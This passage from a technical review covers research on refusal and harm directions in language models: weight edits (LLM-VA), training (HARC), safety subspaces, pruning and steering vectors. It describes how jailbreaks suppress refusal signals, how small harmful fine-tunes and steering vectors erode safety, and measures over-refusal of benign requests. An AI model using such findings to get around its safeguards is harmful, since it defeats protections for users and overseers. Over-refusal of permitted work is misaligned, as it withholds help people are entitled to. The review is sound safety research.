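jamies, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised a related objection. The "refusal rate" in the published results was the rate of "No" replies, but "No" is an answer to the question, and a true refusal would decline to answer it. On this view the refusal direction had failed to cause a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusing. jamies accepted that the contrast between the two directions still stood.

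The researchers replied that the prompt had asked for one of two words, and that they named the refusal direction for its effect, which is to make a model produce words of refusal that suit the context. That effect may be shallower than deciding to decline. They said that without that instruction, steering would give a mix of outright refusals and replies close to "No". Their evidence is therefore stronger for what the harmfulness direction represents than for what the refusal direction does.

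### Separate directions can still be connected

A right angle between the harm and refusal directions does not make them independent, just as it didn't for the several refusal directions described earlier. Suppose every harmful request gives the activation (1, 1) and every harmless one gives (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet the component along either one perfectly predicts the component along the other.

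Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested the connection between recognising harm and refusing in OLMo-3-7B by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction changed the model's tendency to refuse. Swapping more of its representation of morality changed its moral judgements further but had little additional effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore depends on a harm signal, but about three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on a broader range of moral content.

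The two signals also seem to have different origins. OLMo's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so later training must have built most of it. Harm recognition emerges earlier. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) detected harmful intent in the activations of 12 models, mostly small ones, including pretrained models and models modified not to refuse. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 98% of the time.

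Harm recognition is also hard to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harm signal. Recognition also largely survived the weight pruning described earlier. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. A detector built from Qwen2's harm signal caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

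### LLM-VA: making the answer follow the judgement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*LLM-VA*, 2026) edit a model's weights so that whether it answers a request depends on whether it classes the request as benign or toxic. At each layer, they train one linear classifier to separate benign requests from toxic ones and another to separate answered requests from refused ones. The classifiers give a benign direction and an answer direction, which were nearly at right angles in all 12 models tested.

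The edit sets the layer's output along a to match its output along b:

new component along a = (σₐ / σ_b) × component along b

The ratio corrects for how widely the components spread along each direction. Suppose a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and the spreads are equal. A toxic request gives the output (2, −3). The second number correctly marks the request as toxic, but the first pushes the model towards answering. The edit copies the second number into the first, giving (−3, −3), so the layer now pushes towards refusal. For a benign request that the layer wrongly pushed towards refusal, the edit changes (−1, 4) to (4, 4). The edit corrects both mistakes, provided that the second number classifies the request correctly. The method makes the smallest weight change that achieves this in selected layers, then recomputes the directions and repeats, for up to 30 rounds.

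Zhang and colleagues take the right angle between the two directions as a sign that judging a request and answering it are independent in the model. But if a model refused every toxic request and no others, both classifiers would receive the same labels and learn the same direction. The angle therefore depends partly on how often the chosen prompts lead the model to refuse benign requests or answer toxic ones, and many of the benign prompts came from ORFuzzSet, a collection designed to provoke over-refusal.

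Across 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful compliance fell by an average of 18.5 percentage points and over-refusal by 22. F1, which combines the share of answered requests that were benign with the share of benign requests answered, rose from 0.56 to 0.77. That was 11.45% higher than for AlphaSteer, the best competing method, which only adjusts the strength of the answer direction. LLM-VA had the highest F1 in eight of the 12 models. The edited models kept 95.9% of their scores on six tests of language and mathematics, and 91.6% on mathematics alone.

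Zhang and colleagues chose their test requests from those the original models had handled wrongly, which raises the same selection problem as Joad and colleagues' steering tests. One control suggests that selection does not explain the whole gain. Replacing both directions with random ones at right angles to the originals lowered F1 by 24.82% on average, roughly to its starting level.

The joint gain was much less reliable on datasets that the method had not used. These results are for harmful requests from AdvBench and benign ones from OR-Bench:

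| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Benign requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% → 7.7% | 48.2% → 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.4% → 27.3% | 7.3% → 37.3% |
| Phi-4 15B | 0.2% → 0.8% | 72.7% → 53.4% |

Every model got worse on at least one of five such datasets, though three models' losses were all under one percentage point. Mistral's result is an ordinary trade-off. Zhang and colleagues point out that datasets differ in what counts as harmful, so a judgement learned from one can be wrong by the standards of another.

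### HARC: training both signals together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) use fine-tuning instead of a formula. They first examined successful jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model to play an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active. Rewording the request did the reverse, and hiding it in code suppressed both. For the persona and reworded attacks, the harm signal became strong again once the model was writing its harmful answer.

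HARC therefore trains both signals, in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the response. Let p_harm and p_refuse be the cosines between the activations and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refuse)

and for a harmless one it is

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse)

Chua and colleagues add examples of refusals to harmful requests and a penalty for changing the model's responses to benign ones.

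They call this coupling, but neither formula makes one signal depend on the other. If p_harm is 0.2 and p_refuse is 0.6, the penalty is 0.3, all of it from the harm signal. A network could reduce both penalties with two separate detectors that respond to the same prompts. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. This is consistent with a causal link between the signals, but also with two separate detectors that received the same training. Suppressing the harm signal in the trained model and counting refusals would show whether refusal depends on that signal.

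GPT-4o rated the responses to four kinds of jailbreak, and the harm score is those ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal. The last column is the average of five tests of general ability.

| Model | Version | Harm score | XSTest | CoCoNot | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% | 0.668 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 27.5% | 0.647 |
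| | Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 5.4% | 0.666 |
| | RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 80.5% | 0.551 |
| | HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 8.1% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 0.632 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 0.714 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.257 | 33.9% | 40.9% | 0.630 |
| | Circuit Breakers | 0.509 | 5.7% | 8.1% | 0.701 |
| | RepBend | 0.019 | 100% | 100% | 0.462 |
| | HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 0.717 |

Training with DPO and steering with CAST, which adds a refusal vector only under certain conditions, both reduced harm but increased over-refusal. HARC clearly improved both harmlessness and helpfulness in Qwen. In Llama, it reduced over-refusal on XSTest but increased it slightly on CoCoNot.

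Coupling the signals explains only part of this improvement. Chua and colleagues also trained versions without the coupling penalties, keeping the refusal examples and the penalty for changing benign responses. In Llama, this achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction in harm on three of the attacks, and about 60% of its reduction in XSTest over-refusal. In Qwen, it achieved half of the reduction in harm but none of the reduction in over-refusal. Circuit Breakers, which pushes the activations for harmful material away from their usual values, also gave Qwen a smaller joint gain. Any competent method might therefore have produced some of the improvement.

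Results from larger models support the same conclusion. HARC cut the harm score of Llama-3.1-70B from 0.618 to 0.064, but over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest and from 2.0% to 7.4% on CoCoNot. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the harm score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, while over-refusal on CoCoNot rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Both models started with very little over-refusal, so there was less room to reduce it.

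The scores for particular attacks may also be specific to these models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on the same data with different random seeds, then gave them the same safety training. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 27% of pairs.

### Before and after the link

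LLM-VA is the clearer case for interpreting a joint gain, because its formula creates the link between the two signals. Safety and helpfulness may therefore depend on one mechanism in the edited model even if they did not in the original. Higher scores on both do not prove that a shared mechanism existed before the edit, because the gain can come from connecting signals that were separate or only loosely connected.

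The usual test can mislead here. In the example above, the toxic request's output changed from (2, −3) to (−3, −3), so the judgement, which is the second number, stayed the same. Holding it at its old value would therefore remove neither gain, and its mediated share would be zero, even though both gains depend on it. Holding the first number at its old value would remove both gains. An experimenter has to change the judgement to see what it now controls. Raising it from −3 to 3 before the edit takes effect leaves the original model's first number at 2, but changes the edited model's from −3 to 3.

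Experiments on the original and edited models can therefore give opposite answers and both be correct. Researchers who claim a shared mechanism should specify the model and its stage of training. A new link may also disappear with further fine-tuning. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a HARC-trained Llama on harmful examples, about 160 were enough to return its vulnerability to the original level. With Circuit Breakers, it took about 400.

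### One harm signal or many

Both methods assume that a single direction captures whether a request is harmful. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The researchers trained probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, and at all but one layer a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes. However, the safe examples were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so the common direction may partly separate one dataset's style from another's. One of the 55 categories, tax planning, is also not clearly a harm. New probes were still accurate after the researchers removed the directions that the first probes had found, so a single direction does not contain all the information about harmfulness. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, which follows the training of Olmo 3 7B, also found that the directions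 for different harms lie in a shared space but do not converge on a single direction.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used closer comparisons, pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and wording. One pair consists of requests for a plan to grow illegal cannabis at scale and a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes at scale. Both prompts end in the same words, so the last word can't explain the difference between them. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 categories of harm, then subtracted the part that lay along a general harm direction.

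They added the leftover directions to harmless requests and repeated the reply inversion test in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The directions for hate and violence and for adult content often changed the answer to "Certainly", while several others had little effect. Ranking the categories by this effect gave similar results in all three models, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. The models agreed less when the categories were ranked by how often their directions caused refusals, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80.

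Within each model, categories that seemed more harmful generally caused more refusals too, but there were exceptions. In Qwen, the leftover direction for hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The direction for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. These figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers steered more tokens in the refusal experiment. Even so, linking refusal to a general harm signal might correct mistakes in one category and miss them in another, and an average over all categories would hide this.

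The leftover directions usually also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, although they had no component along it at the layer where the researchers added them. If an experimenter holds the general direction fixed at one layer, the network may therefore partly rebuild it a few layers later, and the experimenter may underestimate how much of a joint gain depends on recognising harm.

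## Whether safety can be separated from ability in a model's weights

LLM-VA and HARC change a model's weights to alter a few directions in its activations. Other researchers study the weights themselves to find out whether training stores safety in a part of the network that other abilities don't need. If it does, a joint gain could easily come from two separate changes made at once, but if safety and ability can't be separated in the weights, a shared cause becomes more plausible.

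Two studies seem to disagree about whether safety can be separated from ability. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no set of weight directions specific to safety. Orgad and colleagues found a tiny set of weights that models need to give harmful answers but mostly don't need for other tasks. Both studies rely largely on benchmarks such as mathematics and factual questions, so they measure ability more than helpfulness as users rate it.

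### Filtering an update by direction

Fine-tuning changes each of a model's weight matrices, and the change to each matrix is called an update. Some methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning assume that alignment training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, defines a "safety subspace", a set of directions in weight space responsible for the model's safe behavior. These methods filter later updates according to those directions.

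Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version. A singular value decomposition then split the difference into directions, ranked by how much of the change lay along each. If the columns of U are the top k directions, any later update Δ has a part inside their subspace and a part outside it:

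inside = U Uᵀ Δ

outside = Δ − U Uᵀ Δ

The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update that lies inside:

energy kept = (sum of squared entries of U Uᵀ Δ) / (sum of squared entries of Δ)

Suppose the update to a tiny layer has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and alignment training changed only the first row. Projecting the update onto that direction keeps (3, 1) and sets the second row to zero. This keeps 10/14, or about 0.71, of the update's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries. In a large matrix, projecting onto a random half of the directions would keep about half the energy.

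The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. For both updates, the energy retained rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions. Neither update was concentrated in the directions that alignment training had changed most.

The alignment directions did have a larger effect on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics and had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests from 1 to 5. Their published scores give the following shares of each update's effect when only half of the directions remain:

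| Model | Maths gain kept, alignment directions | Maths gain kept, random directions | Harmfulness kept, alignment directions | Harmfulness kept, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply sensitive directions, along which any change has a large effect, good or bad. The table mostly supports this conclusion, although the advantage over random directions averages about 12 percentage points for mathematics and 24 for harmfulness. That difference may come from the scales, since a harmfulness rating can jump once refusals begin to fail, whereas mathematics accuracy may improve more gradually.

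### Trying to filter out the harm

In a second experiment, closer to what a company might face, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, making up 20% of the total. Training on the mixture raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. They then removed the part of the update that lay inside the alignment subspace, hoping to undo the increase in harmfulness while keeping the gain in accuracy.

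Mathematics accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Some of this would happen whichever part of the update was removed, because removing any part moves the model back towards its starting point, where it was worse at mathematics and less harmful. The more informative result is that removing the alignment directions reduced mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

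The alignment directions mattered somewhat more for harmfulness in the first experiment and somewhat more for mathematics in the second. If these directions held safety specifically, they should have mattered more for harmfulness in both. The conclusions also held when Ponkshe and colleagues took the directions from models trained only on safe responses, when they used DPO for that training, and when they filtered one layer at a time.

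### Overlap without agreement

The alignment directions might just be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another, using a measure called mode subspace overlap. Let Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, each set made of unit vectors at right angles:

overlap = (sum of squared entries of Q₁ᵀ Q₂) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

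The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. The overlap expected by chance is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by the dimension of the whole space. For example, two planes in a 100-dimensional space that share one line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, compared with 0.02 expected by chance.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, and the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most in the models trained only on safe responses. If a safety subspace existed, one would instead expect the most overlap between the update that added safety and the update that damaged it.

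A shared starting point could explain part of the first result. The mathematics and harmful updates both came from short training runs with the same settings on the same aligned model, while the alignment update came from the developer's own, much longer training. The overlap measure also ignores sign, so an update and its exact reversal have an overlap of 1 even though one undoes the other. A high overlap, like shared neurons, therefore can't show whether two goals support or oppose each other.

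Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar result in the activations, where two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics prompts. This does not rule out the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, because one direction can have little effect on a measure built from many. For example, two 50-dimensional subspaces that share 49 directions and differ completely in the last still have an overlap of 0.98.

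### Pruning a few weights

Orgad and colleagues worked with individual weights instead of directions. They collected 412 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. For each weight w, they computed

score = w × (rate at which the loss rises as w increases)

where the loss is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. If w = 0.5 and the loss changes at a rate of −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The most negative scores belong to the weights that most support harmful answers.

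The researchers then scored every weight for its importance on ordinary instructions and removed the most important ones from the list of candidates. They set the remaining candidates to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

A classifier rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that were willing and specific. Under an attack that normally gets past refusal, pruning cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.04, largely because the model started refusing again. When the researchers also disabled refusal and used a different set of requests, pruning cut the score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned models often produced incoherent text. The reduction also carried over between types of harm.

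The pruned models kept most of their other abilities. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused more often, so some of the pruned weights evidently reduce refusals in the intact model.

The edit's side effects were much larger on harmless requests close to those the models had learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, where models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama's refusal rate on them rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14-billion-parameter version now apologised first in 73% of its responses. In Llama, then, an edit that barely affected general benchmark scores caused a severe trade-off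 between harmlessness and helpfulness on one kind of ordinary request.

### Knowledge is harder to separate

Factual knowledge did not separate in the same way. Pruning the weights behind correct TriviaQA answers also reduced harmful answers, roughly in proportion to the loss of factual accuracy.

This one-sided result makes sense if a harmful answer needs both general knowledge and something more specific. Explaining how to make a poison requires some chemistry, but a model can know the chemistry and still be unable to turn it into instructions. In support of this reading, fine-tuning the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to give harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge must have remained.

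The pruned weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, so those answers must also depend on general language machinery, which could well be shared with helpful answers.

### Separation appears during training

The separation also developed over the course of training. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers they could achieve while losing no more than 10 percentage points of TriviaQA accuracy. They tested the final three versions both with refusal available and with it disabled.

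| Stage of training | Reduction, refusal available | Reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First pretraining stage | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

When the model had only been fine-tuned on example responses, pruning worked mostly by making it refuse. The researchers could impair its ability to produce harmful answers without much damage to its other abilities, but only after preference training. They suggest that alignment training first adds a mechanism for refusing and then makes harmful answers depend on a smaller, more separable set of weights.

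Preference training also meant additional training, and the researchers acknowledge they can't isolate its effect without a controlled experiment. Other models fit their account reasonably well. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, allowed a reduction of only 39.7% with refusal disabled.

If the account is right, safety training can make harm and ability less entangled. A laboratory could then see both harmlessness and helpfulness improve in a model even as the two became easier to separate, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from a shared mechanism.

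### Why both studies can be right

A filter based on directions is far too coarse to isolate the weights that Orgad and colleagues found. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 0.001% of the weights is about 168 out of 16.8 million. The smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested contained 1% of the directions, or about 40 in such a matrix. Each direction generally mixes all the rows, so removing those 40 would change almost every weight, including any that contributed only to harmful answers.

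The two studies also examined different behaviours. Ponkshe and colleagues measured how fine-tuning weakens safe behaviour, which depends heavily on whether the model still refuses. Orgad and colleagues mainly studied whether a model can produce harmful text once it has stopped refusing. A model could store that ability in a few separable weights even if refusal were spread across the same directions as everything else. When Orgad and colleagues looked for where each behaviour was located, however, they found that refusal depended on a narrow band of five to seven consecutive layers, while harmful answers depended on weights spread much more widely.

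Whether harm can be separated from ability may also depend on model size. Orgad and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and could not separate the two at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but the model also lost significant ability. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues studied no models larger than 7 billion.

The pruning method also favours finding separation, because it spares any weight that matters for ordinary tasks and then tests whether the model can still do those tasks. In the published settings for Llama, the list of weights that most supported harmful answers contained 0.004% of the network, but the researchers reported pruning no more than about 0.001%. This suggests that roughly three quarters of the list was also among the 0.07% of weights most important for ordinary instructions, whereas chance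 alone would produce almost no overlap.

By this estimate, the weights behind harmful answers in Llama overlapped heavily with those behind benign ones, much as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect, but a small remainder was separate enough to prune. Orgad and colleagues say they aimed to show that a separable set exists, so it was reasonable for them to exclude the overlapping weights. Someone studying joint gains would want to keep those weights, since a shared mechanism would most likely be among them.

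### Steering each training step away from a conflict

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to keep the goals separate during safety training. Their method periodically computes two gradients of the model's loss on ordinary data, one from 200 examples about helpfulness and one from 200 about truthfulness. It then removes any part of each safety gradient that lies along the directions of those two gradients.

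In the two-component model used earlier, the gradients were (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.8) for harmlessness. An ordinary safety step lowers helpfulness in proportion to 0.6 and raises harmlessness in proportion to 1. Removing the part of the step along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which doesn't affect helpfulness to first order but raises harmlessness in proportion to only 0.64.

These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with higher scores better in every column:

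| Safety training | Resistance to jailbreaks | Refusal of toxic requests | Short factual questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 64.33 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 90.48 | 64.20 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
| The same, with projection | 87.37 | 57.60 | 3.61 | 63.03 |
| DPO | 63.60 | 41.40 | 1.57 | 63.22 |
| The same, with projection | 72.64 | 49.40 | 3.35 | 63.40 |

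With fine-tuning, the projection recovered most of the lost ability and slightly reduced safety, as the theory predicts. Most of the safety gain therefore didn't depend on conflict with ability. With DPO, the projection improved all four scores over ordinary DPO. The theory doesn't explain the extra safety because, to first order, a projected step can't reduce the safety loss faster than the full step. Llama's results with DPO were closer to a trade-off, with the projection raising instruction following from 41.22 to 63.77 but lowering resistance to jailbreaks from 97.66 to 85.89.

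Some of what was counted as ability may have been willingness to answer. The training taught the models to refuse, and Qwen's accuracy on short factual questions fell by three quarters after fine-tuning. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 73.5% to 72.0%, so it probably retained most of its knowledge. Sun and colleagues also tested refusal only on requests that a model should refuse, so a more cautious model would have scored as safer.

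The projection removes the part of the safety gradient along the ability directions even when that part would improve ability, so it can prevent joint gains. If the harmlessness gradient had been (0.6, 0.8), the full step would have raised both scores, but the projected step would again have left helpfulness unchanged. A rule that removed only conflicting parts would keep such gains. Recording how often the two gradients agree would also show directly whether training was finding changes that served both goals.

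### Directions that meet later in training

Sun and colleagues had to keep recomputing the ability directions during DPO. When they computed them only once, at the start, accuracy on the short factual questions was 1.50%, no better than without the method. So two goals that don't interfere at one point in training may interfere a little later.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how this could happen. It aims to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's safety. They describe how sensitive safe behaviour is to each change in the weights with a matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix. For a small change d,

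loss of safety ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

Most of this loss comes from a few directions, so on this view safety is concentrated in a small part of weight space. Training on a task whose gradient starts at right angles to those directions can still harm safety, because the gradient changes as the weights move and can turn towards those directions.

A simple example is a model with two weights, x and y, that both start at 0. Safety depends only on y and falls by 50y². Fine-tuning on a new task moves x at a rate of about 1 and y at a rate equal to x, so y isn't moving at the start. After time t, x is about t and y is about t² / 2, so safety has fallen by about 12.5t⁴. Doubling the training time from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4 therefore makes the loss of safety 16 times larger, increasing it from about 0.02 to about 0.32.

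Springer and colleagues prove that safety loss grows at least as fast as a fourth-power law predicts early in training, if the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions strongly enough. The damage they call inevitable depends on that condition. They did not measure the turning in real models because it would take too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

Their experiments partly support this. Fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 ordinary mathematics problems raised its harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same data raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, and the score was 1.10 when only a small number of added weights were trained. Applying the formula above to whole updates generally distinguished the more damaging datasets when all the weights were trained, but not when only the added weights were. The formula also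 gives larger updates higher scores regardless of their direction, so it doesn't measure overlap alone.

The few sensitive directions may not be specific to safety either. Neural networks commonly have a handful of directions along which their outputs change sharply, and Ponkshe and colleagues interpreted the alignment directions this way. One could check by also computing F for ordinary conversations and seeing whether the same directions dominate.

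The theory implies that when one intervention raises both helpfulness and harmlessness, a clean separation between the two gains at one checkpoint may not last. Suppose researchers split an update into one part that raises helpfulness and another that raises harmlessness. Further training on the helpfulness part alone could still start to change the weights in directions that safety depends on. Harmlessness would then fall, even though the two gains had separate sources.

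## Steering vectors that change safety as a side effect

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so its effects are easier to separate than those of further training. A vector meant to improve one quality often lowers safety as well. If researchers can remove the safety loss and keep the improvement, the two effects did not need the same component. Researchers could then try the same procedure on a vector that improves both helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

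### Ordinary goals, weaker refusals

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models with vectors built only from benign requests. One vector made the models more compliant, and the other made them answer in JSON, a format that software can read. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers to 400 openly harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. The compliance vector raised that rate in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%.

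The compliance result is unsurprising, since that vector is a reversed refusal vector. The JSON result is more informative because a formatting rule has nothing to do with harm. Both vectors also helped an automated attack that rewrites a request until the model complies. The attack succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2, 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector.

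Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed token probabilities most at the start of a reply. Models usually begin a refusal in those first few tokens, and a reply that opens with a JSON bracket is less likely to become a refusal. If this is the main cause of the drop in safety, the JSON vector might not affect the model's recognition of harm.

Some losses appear only under attack. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* compared five ways of steering against over-refusal, all of them adjusted to preserve refusals of harmful requests. These are the results for three of them in Llama-3.1-8B, as changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 1:

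| Steering method | Benign requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual scores) | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Over-refusal direction, without the common part | +0.09 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

The last method is the split that Wang, Hu and colleagues developed, which had seemed to work fairly well on ordinary harmful requests. Across the other three models, the five methods lowered safety under jailbreaks by 0.05 to 0.18. The paper's explanation is that a jailbreak makes the activations of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to the disguised harmful ones. A split that works on ordinary harmful requests therefore still needs to be tested on jailbreaks.

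### Overlap with the refusal direction

Overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction is the obvious candidate explanation for these losses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models and vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. In five of the models, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how the vector changed the success of one simple attack. That is a strong relationship, even though the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

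The researchers then subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. If the overlap caused the change in safety, this should have removed most of the change, but it shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction and that later layers may rebuild what the subtraction removed. If refusal does involve several directions, vectors that oppose the known one would tend to oppose the others too. The overlap would then predict the loss of safety well, even though it causes only a small part of that loss.

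Overlap may predict poorly outside that setting. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation, and a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal. Ong and colleagues mostly used ordinary prompts and no jailbreaks, so the two studies measured different things.

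Two behaviours could also affect each other in opposite directions. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made responses disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

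One pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate responses, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. This is a plausible source of joint gains, because one change in elaboration could lead graders to give higher scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects, so matching responses for length would not rule out this explanation.

As with refusal directions, steering vectors at right angles can still have linked effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) subtracted one behaviour's direction from another behaviour's vector. Steering with the remaining vector could still produce the first behaviour, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in three test cases. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) accordingly measures how similar two directions are separately from how much steering one behaviour affects the other.

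### Learning which direction to remove

Instead of subtracting a known direction, researchers can search for the one whose removal has the right effects. Suppose a steering vector is v = (3, 4), where the first coordinate drives the intended behaviour and the second drives the loss of safety. Removing the direction r = (0, 1) gives

(3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0)

The vector keeps its purpose and loses its safety cost. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which direction plays the part of r. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned it by solving a constrained optimisation problem:

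v* = v − (r · v) r

choose r to minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_refusal ≤ ε_f

L_safety measures how much less likely typical refusal words become on harmful prompts, compared with the unsteered model. L_effect measures how far the model's word probabilities under v* depart from those under v, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. L_refusal measures how much more likely refusal words become on benign prompts. The researchers set ε_f to zero, so the cleaned vector should not add any false refusals. The training objective combines the three:

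L_safety + λ_e (L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f (L_refusal − ε_f)

The multipliers λ adjust during training as in *Safe RLHF*.

The tested vectors were for power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and self-awareness, which here meant the model's confidence in its own language abilities. The search used plain harmful requests and three simple attacks, and the tests added three automated attacks. The table shows the average attack success rate.

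| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
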